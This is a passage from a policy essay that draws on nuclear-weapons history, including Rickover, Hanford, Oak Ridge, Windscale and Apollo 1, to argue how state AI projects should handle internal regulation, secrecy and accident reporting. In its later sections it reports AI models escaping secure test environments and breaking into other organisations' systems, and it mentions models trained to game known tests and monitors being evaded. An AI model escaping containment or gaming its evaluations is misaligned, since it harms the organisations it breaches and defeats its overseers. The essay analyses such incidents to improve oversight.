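Commercial nuclear power did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chose the first captain of *Nautilus* to lead it. American power stations became considerably more reliable over the next two decades. The NRC also oversaw them from outside, so this is evidence that an inside regulator can work alongside an outside one, but not that it can replace one. NASA set up an independent technical authority, using the Navy's programmes as a model, after losing the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, and reorganised it within a couple of years.

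An organisation can copy technical authority and long terms of office by changing its rules. Careful selection of staff is harder to copy, because training enough people takes years and managers have to leave posts empty in the meantime. Rickover also had strong support in Congress, which kept him in his job when the Navy tried to retire him in the 1950s. A new internal regulator without such allies would be much easier to overrule.

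### The Energy Department's new safety orders

The Department of Energy has recently moved away from several of these practices. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the aim of starting them by July 4, 2026. Private designs like these would normally go to the NRC, but the department approved them itself under the new pilot programme. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NRC was only consulting, and that the department had asked universities for volunteers to help speed up safety reviews.

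Officials then rewrote the department's safety orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. Brumfiel (2026) compared the old and new orders in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* and found that the new ones were more than 750 pages shorter, about a third of the original length.

| Subject | Earlier orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation below the legal limit | Keep it as low as reasonably achievable | No such requirement |
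| Critical safety systems | A designated engineer for each one | No such requirement |
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Site security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order, 23 pages |

Removing the engineer for each safety system may be the most worrying cut in the table, because that role is the closest equivalent to Rickover's principle of personal responsibility. The radiation rule is more debatable. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, told Brumfiel that some operators had applied it too strictly and that it was worth reconsidering, but she still thought the changes should have been discussed publicly. The department published the orders only after reporters revealed that they existed.

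AI was part of the reason for the hurry. E&E News' *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* describes the pilot programme as part of a push to power AI data centres, and quotes a January 2026 memo saying that the radiation change had "high" urgency for the companies taking part. But none of the reactors would supply a data centre by July. The Department of Energy's *The Golden Era of American Nuclear Energy Has Arrived* (2026) reports that four of them achieved a chain reaction by the deadline. The department expects electricity from 2027. At least two of the four tests were at zero power, so the reactor produced almost no heat. The department says one of these tests confirmed that the reactor could operate safely, but a test that produces so little heat is weak evidence for that.

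In August 2026 the Department of Energy also revised its rules for national laboratories and weapons plants. Its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) argues that the changes follow three decades of independent advice to simplify the rules and keep rigorous safety standards. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior members of Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, count 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) puts the total at about 58.

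Murray and Kaptur object that the changes remove standard reporting of incidents and injuries, and they want the department's inspector general to find out how much influence contractors had. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) goes further, describing the changes as a reversal of the reforms that followed the Cold War. Simpler rules are not always weaker. No results from the plants yet show whether these are, and such results will be harder to get without standard incident reports.

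The NRC is also loosening its rules, but in public. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that it has proposed dropping the same radiation principle while keeping the dose limits. Its independence is also limited. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May) notes that a president may remove NRC commissioners only for just cause, yet Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a former chairman, in 2025. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use test results from the department's reactors in applications for commercial licences (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial reactor differs from the test one. This is efficient, but it means the outside regulator will sometimes rely on evidence produced under the rules of the department, which promotes nuclear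 power.

### A ministry that builds and certifies an AI model

If a ministry both trains a frontier model and decides whether it is safe to use, its evaluators will report their doubts to the officials who promised the launch date. Those officials could then approve the model on condition that the tests are finished later, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1956 with a reactor near Detroit. A conditional permit is more dangerous for an AI model than it was for the reactor, which couldn't harm anyone until it had fuel. The model could do damage, or someone could steal it, before the tests were finished.

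An inside regulator with real power would be better. The ministry could give a technical authority its own engineers, a director with a long fixed term and the right to refuse a release. Programme managers would then choose only among options the authority had accepted, and a named engineer would be responsible for each safeguard. But SUBSAFE's inspectors know what a sound pipe joint looks like, whereas no equally reliable test shows whether a model will behave as intended. Naval Reactors also kept one basic type of reactor for decades, while developers replace frontier models within months. The authority would probably be most effective where standards are clearer, such as in controlling who can copy the model and checking that staff have completed the required tests.

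An outside regulator would need a law that explicitly covers the government's own models. Otherwise the ministry's lawyers could argue, as the Department of Energy's did, that its secret work falls under a different statute. The law should also apply regardless of who owns the model. The reactor pilot programme let private companies move from NRC oversight to oversight by a department that was trying to help them meet a deadline, and AI developers might become government contractors for the same reason.

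An outside regulator would have difficulty recruiting, as congressional staff warned about nuclear regulation in the 1950s, because the ministry and the AI companies would want the same experts. But an inside regulator would have to compete for them too, and Rickover took years to build his staff and standards. A new AI ministry would start with neither, and it might be racing hardest then, so it would be unwise to wait for an inside regulator to prove itself before creating an outside one.

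## Deciding what to keep secret and from whom

An outside regulator can do little if the ministry it checks can withhold test results from it. The plutonium plants kept secrets from four groups: the rival, their own workers and engineers, overseers, and the public. Officials often treated secrecy from all four as a single decision, but each kind has its own benefits and dangers. Workers and overseers can hold clearances, so a project can usually inform them without informing the rival, but the rival will also learn anything the project tells the public.

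### Secrets worth keeping from a rival

Bomb designs needed protection. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The theft probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Fuchs had a clearance and worked at the centre of the project, so dividing information between sites did not stop him.

Secrecy sometimes made people safer too. The American government's official 1945 account, reproduced in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter XII. The Work On The Atomic Bomb*, gives "secrecy and safety" as the reasons for choosing an isolated site for the bomb laboratory. According to an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, decided against building the production reactors near Knoxville partly because traces of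 radioactivity would reach the city and reveal the work. They were built at Hanford instead, where far fewer people lived nearby.

But secrecy towards a rival can also stop safety methods from spreading. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission prepared a pamphlet on how its plants handled radioactive waste. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), whose 1990s investigation covered radioactive releases, the Defense Department objected that describing Hanford's methods for reducing contamination might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. The American military therefore had a reason to prefer that Soviet plants keep releasing contamination that could reveal them. In October 1949 the commission decided to release the pamphlet without any figures. Mayak's heaviest dumping of waste into the Techa began five months later. Better American advice might not have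 prevented it, since Mayak's managers were in a hurry.

The United States was more open about a later safety device, the coded locks it was fitting to nuclear weapons. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit them too. This was in America's own interest, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, whereas pollution from Mayak mostly hurt Soviet citizens. A rival's accident with a powerful AI model could also do harm across borders, so a state AI project would have a selfish reason to share safety methods with that rival.

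### What workers at Oak Ridge did not know

The plants at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, from ordinary uranium. Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes how compartmentalisation nearly caused a criticality accident there. The Army wanted to confine knowledge of the bomb to Los Alamos. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the staff below them didn't know what the work was for.

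Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, managed to visit Oak Ridge only because the staff there kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and were astonished when he asked whether it might explode.

The Army's mistake had a simple logic:

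1. A bomb needed roughly 20 kilograms of uranium-235.
2. The plant would never have that much purified material in one place, so officials assumed it was safe.
3. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. A chain reaction in a solution therefore needs far less uranium.

Feynman says a chain reaction in water takes less than a hundredth of the uranium-235 a bomb needs. The minimum is actually about 0.8 kilograms, or a twenty-fifth of a bomb's 20 kilograms, but that was still little enough to fit in one tank.

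J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with calculations of the safe amounts. Feynman found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Workers could easily fix the problems by spacing the boxes further apart and adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons.

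The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining them. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow the rules without understanding how they worked, and that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers began redesigning the plants. Feynman was probably right that the staff needed an explanation. A rule about spacing boxes in a room doesn't cover boxes in the next room, but someone who knows that neutrons can pass through a wall would think to check there too.

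Feynman told this story in a lecture about thirty years later and exaggerated parts of it. The plant would not have "blown up", to use his words, but a burst of radiation could have killed people nearby. Other sources support the main facts. *Searching for a response* (2019), a scholarly paper on his wartime work, also reports that Oppenheimer sent him to prevent inexpert technicians from accidentally starting a chain reaction. Los Alamos records confirm how isolated the sites were, showing that even Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the production plants until November 1943.

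Dixon Callihan, who later led criticality research at Oak Ridge, gives a more favourable picture in *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* (1985). He was confident that the designers of one plant, K-25, had recognised the hazard early, and he noted that K-25 set up its own safety study in 1945. The two accounts may not conflict, because *How a 26 year old physicist may have saved Oak Ridge*, from the local tourism site Explore Oak Ridge, dates Feynman's mission to 1944 and places it at another plant, Y-12. Compartmentalisation could easily have left one plant better informed than the other.

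The Army gained very little from this secrecy. Physicists had published the effects of slow neutrons in the 1930s, so German scientists already knew the principle that the Army was keeping from Oak Ridge's workers.

Keeping staff ignorant can also slow a project. At Los Alamos, young soldiers ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, they finished nine in three months, which is nine times the rate. Some of the improvement came from a change of supervisor, but Feynman credits the soldiers with inventing several of the faster methods.

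### The Green Run at Hanford

On December 2–3, 1949, Hanford deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine in an experiment called the Green Run. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August, and the Air Force wanted to estimate how much plutonium the Soviets were making. Plutonium plants give off radioactive gases, which instruments might detect from a distance. But aircraft on earlier test flights had lost track of Hanford's gases within two miles, because the plant had reduced its emissions. The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the contractor, General Electric, therefore agreed to increase Hanford's emissions for one run.

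The operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and they turned off the scrubbers, which normally removed about 90% of the iodine. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the short cooling time imitated Soviet operations, which American officials presumed were less careful. Cutting 74 days of cooling, or 9.25 half-lives, leaves about 600 times as much iodine-131, and turning off the scrubbers lets ten times as much of that iodine escape. With normal cooling and scrubbing, the same fuel would have released about one curie.

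Planners expected the Green Run to release about 4,000 curies of iodine. The test report recorded 7,800, and in 1992 a researcher recalculated the release as about 11,000. The reported 7,800 curies is only about 1% of what Hanford released between 1944 and 1947, but the Green Run was almost certainly the plant's largest release in a single day.

The weather was bad, and much of the iodine came down near the plant. Some vegetation had 400 times the iodine level that Hanford considered permissible over the long term, and iodine in some animals' thyroids reached about 80 times the limit. Two of the officials involved later disagreed about whether the contractor or the Air Force had decided to go ahead despite the weather.

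Nobody warned the people living near Hanford about the 1949 test. ACHRE concluded that the health effects were quite limited, but this was partly luck, because nobody knew at the time that people would get most of their dose by drinking milk. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, wrote afterwards that the plant's radiation safety staff would resist repeating the test.

The public first learned of the Green Run in 1986, when the government released old Hanford records. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Environmental Studies* describes how members of a local group, the Hanford Education Action League, combed through the documents while the journalist Karen Dorn Steele reported on them. The government declassified most of the test report in 1989, but according to GAO, the Air Force was still withholding several passages in 1993.

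ACHRE separates three things that officials can hide about a dangerous activity: that there is a risk, why they are taking it, and how the technology works. It accepts that the purpose of the Green Run had to be secret, since the Soviet Union could otherwise have taken countermeasures. Hanford might still have disclosed the risk by warning people of a temporary release without mentioning the Air Force. But even that might have made Soviet analysts curious, and ACHRE did not feel able to judge whether a warning would have been safe.

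The test's benefits are also doubtful. The Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work do not mention the test. Because the plan was secret, the people who would bear the risk could not ask whether the test was worth it.

Hanford's everyday secrecy served both security and public relations. In 1946 a biologist, Karl Herde, posed as an Agriculture Department specialist to measure iodine in farm animals without alarming their owners. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing. Officials worried about public reaction and feared that contamination figures would reveal how much plutonium Hanford was making. For many years they gave the public no figures or warnings about the fish. The security argument may have been sound, but it is less convincing because the officials also had something embarrassing to hide.

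### Secrecy around Mayak

Ozersk, Mayak's closed town, appeared on no public map. Residents needed passes to come and go, and officials told them little about the local contamination. People in the villages outside knew even less. When the authorities ordered villagers to stop using the Techa River, they did not say it was radioactive, so the order must have seemed arbitrary to people who could see nothing wrong with the water.

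The 1957 explosion sent most of its fallout away from Ozersk and over villages. The authorities moved about 1,100 people within ten days. About 9,600 more waited between eight months and almost two years to be moved, and officials did not tell them why they had to leave. An honest warning could have helped them avoid the most contaminated food, although poor villagers had little to eat besides what they grew.

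Soviet secrecy was better at keeping the accident from people living nearby than from the United States. CIA files released in 1977 show that the agency had heard about the accident within a few years. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge it until 1989.

### Papers withheld for fear of lawsuits

Courts, insurers and trade unions were among the few outsiders who could put pressure on the American weapons plants in the 1940s. In 1947 Atomic Energy Commission officials tried to keep evidence from them. In a memorandum that April, Colonel O. G. Haywood called for secrecy for documents that referred to experiments on humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In some of these experiments, doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium to study how much the body retained.

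That autumn, officials at Oak Ridge complained to headquarters about papers on contaminated soil and water around the plants and on hazards to employees. They argued that releasing such papers led to more insurance claims, worse labour relations and public hostility. These were reasons to withhold the papers from Americans rather than from the Soviet Union.

Withholding evidence from people who might object can prolong a harmful release, because it removes their pressure to fix the problem. Fernald's neighbours got the plant's records out only by suing. If they had seen the records earlier, they might have forced the plant to control its uranium dust while it was still releasing large amounts.

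### Whether secrecy caused accidents or only hid them

Secrecy nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge, but knowing the physics was not enough to keep people safe. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reviews four accidents at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946. In the last, the physicist Louis Slotin, who had guided the safety experiments for K-25 earlier that year, offered to demonstrate a near-critical assembly "in about two minutes". His experiment started a chain reaction that exposed eight people to radiation, and he died nine days later. Malenfant blames managers for failing to introduce proper controls and procedures after the earlier accidents.

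Y-12 had a criticality accident in June 1958. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* records that wash water mixed with a solution containing 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235. Feynman had visited fourteen years earlier, so ignorance of slow neutrons can't have been the explanation.

The plants also improved despite secrecy. By 1949, Hanford's daily iodine releases had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak, while the public still knew nothing about them. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission brought in an advisory panel, which judged that wartime levels of risk were no longer appropriate, and a working group on stack gases followed in 1948. A secret programme can therefore correct itself if the right experts see the data and managers listen to them.

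The Green Run is the strongest example here of secrecy itself contributing to the harm. Officials would have found it very hard to announce that they planned to release thousands of curies of iodine over farms and towns, so secrecy probably made the decision possible. In most of the other cases here, secrecy hid the harm or made it last longer. It may have caused more accidents than the record suggests, because an investigator can easily record a worker's mistake without asking what the worker had been allowed to know.

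### The White House's confidential testing process

In August 2026 the American government was working out with AI companies how to carry out the voluntary testing that Trump had ordered in June. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the testing framework by their August 1 deadline but would not say when companies would start using it. They also would not disclose its contents, even though only the tests and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

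OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to meet officials at the White House on August 4. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that a handful of their models had escaped secure testing environments and hacked other organisations. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the testing framework was still not public.

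There are good reasons to classify the tests. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and one who knew the threshold could aim just below it. Detailed tests of hacking ability could also help a criminal. These reasons don't apply to the basic procedure, such as who runs the tests, what happens when a model crosses the threshold and how a company can appeal. A rival would learn almost nothing useful from the procedure. Three of the leading developers had already seen the draft, so the secrecy mainly affected smaller companies and the public.

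Outsiders also need to know who receives the results. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division, were informally reporting to a White House office. People outside the government might never hear if that office disagreed with the testers about a model.

### What a state AI project should keep secret

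A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Someone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. The Soviet Union still needed plutonium after it received Fuchs's information, but a thief with a model's weights needs only enough computers. The project should therefore keep the weights from the rival and the public, and very few employees should be able to copy them. Overseers can test the model on the project's own machines without taking a copy.

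Training methods are also worth keeping secret because they could help a rival catch up, but staff should still learn about any hazards a method creates. For example, if a method tends to make models deceptive, the people who build the monitoring systems need to know.

The Oak Ridge problem is most likely to recur with the results of dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do things like break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Engineers who build a secure testing environment need to know how good the model is at escaping from one. Secrecy in a compartmentalised project could easily cause escapes like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic reported, although it may have had nothing to do with those.

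In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race can become more dangerous when teams learn that a rival is close behind, which is a reason not to publish the scores themselves. The model doesn't cover what happens when teams can see each other's precautions, but a rival has less need to cut corners to win if it knows the other team is being careful. A project should therefore usually publish its precautions but not its exact capabilities, unless people need to know about a capability to protect themselves.

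ACHRE's distinction between a risk and its technical details works well for incident reports. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital needs to know immediately, and the public should hear soon afterwards. The method of attack can stay secret until engineers have fixed the weakness. Security researchers already do something similar with software flaws, often giving the developer 90 days before they publish the details.

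Safety methods should normally be open. In 1956 staff from Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos and Rocky Flats wrote the *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Callihan, Ozeroff and colleagues, 1956), a joint manual on preventing criticality accidents, and the commission issued an unclassified edition the following year. Secret plants could therefore share safety advice without giving away a bomb design. Some AI safety methods are harder to share. A detailed description of a monitoring system could help an attacker get around it, and later models might also learn from that description.

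The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made most information about nuclear weapons and their production secret by default, so safety data stayed hidden unless someone decided to release it. An AI project should instead require officials to write down whom they are keeping each secret from, why, and when the restriction ends. An overseer should be able to challenge the decision, and fear of embarrassment or lawsuits should never be an acceptable reason for secrecy.

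Each additional person with access could leak secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did, and security officials may object to adding inspectors for that reason. But if 2,000 employees already have access, adding 20 inspectors increases the number of possible leakers by only 1%.

The guide below applies these rules.

| Information | Rival | Workers and engineers | Overseer | Public | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
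| Model weights | Secret | Most can use the model but not copy it | Tests it on site | Secret | A thief gets the whole model |
| Training methods | Secret | What their work requires, plus all known hazards | Full access | General description | Details help a rival catch up, but staff can't guard against unknown hazards |
| Dangerous-capability results | Precautions, not scores | Full results for anyone who runs or contains the model | Full access | Precautions, plus any warning people need | Scores can intensify a race, while visible precautions can calm it |
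| Incidents: what happened and who is at risk | Immediate warning if it is in danger | Immediately | Immediately | As soon as people at risk have had a warning | Delay can prolong the harm |
| Incidents: how it happened | After a fix | Immediately, for those who could prevent a repeat | Immediately | After a fix | Early publication could help an attacker |
| Safety methods | Open | Open, with explanations | Open | Open | A rival's accident could harm everyone |
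| Ways to defeat a safeguard | Secret | Those who maintain it | Full access | Secret | Publication would weaken the safeguard |
| Test questions and thresholds | Secret | Evaluators only | Full access | Secret until retired | Developers could train models to the test |
| Rules for testing and release | Open | Open | Open | Open | They reveal little about the model, and outsiders need them to judge the process |

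## Investigating accidents so that they lead to reform

Publishing the facts of an accident does little good unless someone has investigated it properly and has the power to act on the findings. Between 1957 and 1967, five disasters struck state programmes that were racing a rival: the Mayak explosion, the Windscale fire, a Soviet missile explosion in 1960, the Apollo 1 fire and the crash of Soyuz 1. All five led to technical repairs, but only the British and American disasters led to new laws, and neither law gave an outside body power over the organisation that had the accident.

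### Mayak and Windscale

About a week after the explosion in Mayak's waste store lit up the sky, a Chelyabinsk newspaper told readers that they had seen the northern lights. The atomic ministry investigated its own plant. Its commission blamed failed cooling, and the report stayed inside the government. Mayak's director, Mikhail Demyanovich, lost his post. The secret programme still learned something of lasting value from the accident. Engineers improved the cooling and monitoring of the waste tanks, and the ministry opened a research station to study farming on contaminated land. Scientists from the station helped after Chernobyl almost thirty years later.

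Britain couldn't hide the Windscale fire, but it kept most of the investigation secret. Sir William Penney, who led the inquiry, also ran the Atomic Energy Authority's weapons work, though two other members of the inquiry were university professors. They finished their report on October 26, 1957, 16 days after staff discovered the fire. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused to publish it. He was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons information again, and he feared that such a frank report would put Congress off. Congress changed the law to allow the sharing in 1958.

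The public got a shorter official account in November 1957, which blamed poor instruments, weak organisation and errors of judgement by the operating staff. The full report came out in January 1988. Nobody seems to have lost their job, and Ron Gausden, who had managed the piles, later became the government's chief inspector of nuclear installations.

Both piles closed for good. Sir Alexander Fleck, the chairman of the chemical company ICI, led further reviews that recommended a stronger safety organisation within the Authority. In 1959 Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act, which required reactor operators to get a licence and led to a government inspectorate. But the act exempted the Authority, so it did not cover Windscale, even though the fire there had helped bring about the act. Windscale needed a licence only from 1971, when British Nuclear Fuels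 took over the site, and the Authority's remaining sites did not need one until 1990. The United States later made the same choice by exempting its weapons plants from licensing.

### The Nedelin explosion, Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On October 24, 1960, a new Soviet missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur. Engineers were repairing it while it was fueled because their superiors wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution on November 7. A stray electrical command started the second-stage engine, which set fire to the stage below. At least 74 people died, and some estimates exceed 100. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who had been sitting near the rocket to hurry the work along.

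Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, chaired the inquiry into the R-16 missile accident and decided to punish nobody, saying the guilty had already been punished. Engineers changed the missile's electrical system and kept people away from fuelled rockets. The next R-16 flew in February 1961, little more than three months after the accident. Newspapers reported that Nedelin, who was killed in the accident, had died in a plane crash, and Soviet readers did not learn the truth until 1989.

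On January 27, 1967, three American astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo 1 spacecraft during a ground test. The cabin held pure oxygen, in which most things burn fiercely, and the crew couldn't open the hatch in time. NASA appointed a review board made up mainly of its own staff. The board could not identify the exact spark, but it found many faults in design, manufacture and quality control. NASA published the board's findings within ten weeks of the fire.

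NASA also had to answer to Congress, where Senator Walter Mondale asked about a critical 1965 review of North American Aviation, the spacecraft's builder. General Samuel Phillips, who ran the Apollo programme, had overseen the review, and NASA had not told Congress about it. Mondale's questions exposed a management failure that investigators could have missed if they had studied only the burnt cabin. NASA moved Joseph Shea, its manager for the spacecraft, to another job, and North American replaced the head of its space division.

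Engineers fitted a hatch that opened in seconds, replaced flammable materials and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the ground. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which can advise NASA but cannot stop a launch.

Three months after the Apollo fire, Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1's parachute failed. Every earlier uncrewed test flight had run into serious problems. A state commission under Dmitri Ustinov, the senior official for the arms industry, found that the main parachute had stuck in its container. A second Soyuz, due to fly the next day with three men, had the same fault. Engineers enlarged and strengthened the container, then flew several uncrewed tests. The head of the parachute institute lost his post. The Soviet press reported Komarov's death and the parachute failure on the same day, but the public waited about two decades for a fuller account.

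| Disaster | Who investigated | Who saw the report | Who was punished | Technical change | Legal change | How long the public waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1957 | The atomic ministry | Soviet officials | The plant's director | Better cooling and monitoring of waste | None known | 32 years |
| Windscale, 1957 | A committee led by an Authority insider | Ministers and officials | Apparently nobody | Both piles closed | Licensing act of 1959, which exempted the Authority | Four weeks for a summary, 30 years for the report |
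| Nedelin, 1960 | A state commission under Brezhnev | Soviet leaders | Nobody | New electrical design and launch-pad rules | None known | 28 years |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | NASA, then Congress | Everyone | Two managers lost their posts | New hatch, materials and cabin air | Advisory safety panel | Ten weeks |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | A state commission under Ustinov | Soviet officials | Head of the parachute institute | New parachute container, more test flights | None known | Same day for the basic cause, about 20 years for the details |

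### Medvedev's disclosure and the CIA's silence

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the Mayak explosion in a November 1976 article for *New Scientist*. He assumed that Western experts already knew about it, but Sir John Hill, the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as "rubbish". Lev Tumerman, a physicist who had emigrated to Israel, then described driving through the area in 1960 and seeing signs that told motorists not to stop.

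Medvedev found better evidence in Soviet scientific journals. Biologists had published studies of radioactive lakes, fish and animals without explaining where the contamination came from. The species indicated that the site was in the Urals, and the contaminated area was far too large for a deliberate experiment. Researchers at Oak Ridge examined the same literature and agreed that a major accident had occurred, but a group at Los Alamos still argued in 1979 that fallout from bomb tests might explain the contamination.

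The CIA had long known of the accident and could have settled much of this argument, but it said nothing publicly and released its files only after a Freedom of Information Act request. Critics suspected that it wanted to protect the American nuclear industry from bad publicity. It may also have been protecting its sources, and the released files don't make its reasons clear.

American workers might have benefited from knowing about the Soviet explosion, because Hanford also stored hot radioactive waste in tanks. In 1990, a year after the Soviet government admitted the explosion, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to identify and monitor Hanford tanks that might release waste because of rising heat or pressure. The Soviet admission was not the only reason for the order, but the timing suggests that earlier disclosure could have helped. A state AI project therefore shouldn't rely on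 a rival to expose the project's accidents, because the rival may have similar equipment and its own reasons to keep quiet.

### Why some accidents led to more reform

Outside pressure probably matters most when an accident hurts other people but leaves production intact. A producer has its own reasons to repair a fault that damages its product. A missile that explodes on the pad is useless to the army, and a parachute that doesn't open kills a cosmonaut the state wants to celebrate, so Soviet commissions could fix such faults in secret. The villagers along the Techa had no such protection, because Mayak could contaminate their river and still make plutonium.

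Visible harm seems to help bring reform, since both new laws followed accidents that the public knew about, but it isn't enough. Komarov had a state funeral in Red Square, yet the reforms that followed were narrow. Four years later, three more cosmonauts died when Soyuz 11 lost its air during the return to Earth. They had no pressure suits. Soviet crews began wearing them afterwards.

Outside investigators seem to matter less for finding the cause of an accident than for what happens afterwards. Penney, who led the Windscale inquiry, and most members of the Apollo 1 review board were insiders, yet both inquiries were critical. Congress could publish what it learned about NASA and change the law, whereas Penney's report went to a prime minister who had a reason to withhold it.

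Fear of a rival's propaganda doesn't explain the pattern well. NASA published its faults in the middle of the Moon race, and Macmillan was mainly worried about an ally. Soviet leaders may have feared ridicule, but their silence could have harmed both sides. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet press did not report it until 1986. Apollo's engineers might have taken the danger more seriously if they had known about his death, although there had already been oxygen fires in the United States.

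Britain's ability to tolerate a delay probably helped at Windscale, because newer reactors next door could also make plutonium. But programmes can often tolerate more delay than their leaders think. After fatal accidents in 1967, NASA waited more than 20 months to fly astronauts in Apollo and still reached the Moon by its deadline, and the Soviet Union waited 18 months before launching another crew in Soyuz.

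Leaders' careers are the explanation that best fits the record. Efim Slavsky became the Soviet atomic minister two months before the Mayak explosion and ran the ministry until 1986. Brezhnev led the country from 1964 to 1982, and Ustinov was his defence minister from 1976. The Soviet government admitted the Mayak and Nedelin disasters in 1989, after all three had left office. By contrast, James Webb, who ran NASA, needed Congress to approve his budget each year, so being caught in a cover-up could have been worse for him than admitting the faults.

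Five cases can't separate these causes. Three come from the Soviet Union, where censorship would have prevented public reform whatever the other conditions were, and the 1989 admissions came when censorship was loosening generally. The sample also contains only accidents that eventually became public, so it would miss any other programmes that had disasters and reformed in complete secrecy.

### Reporting duties for AI in late 2026

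AI companies now decide much of what the public learns about their accidents. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a health statistics site, and then wrote to a general inbox. OpenAI later apologised for waiting to finish its own investigation first. It did better after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, when it published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation.

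On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its test models had used government and other systems without authorisation, the Super Intelligence Force demanded that all AI companies report incidents immediately and repair the harm. Its leaders called this "not optional", but their statement set out no penalties or means of enforcement (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). The Force was still working on national reporting standards when it met on November 12, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). At the end of that month, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report these incidents.

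| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House demand, October 2026 | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | No stated penalty |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Narrow definition |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as California | 72 hours | Same narrow definition |
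| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Unclear definition |
| Federal guidance, October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | No duty to follow it |

The definitions may be a bigger problem than the deadlines. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta say that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition.

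Lawyers also disagree about whether the EU AI Act covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the law did cover the incident but may not cover future ones. Fischer and Presta think it's uncertain whether the law covered even this one, because the break-in caused no death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

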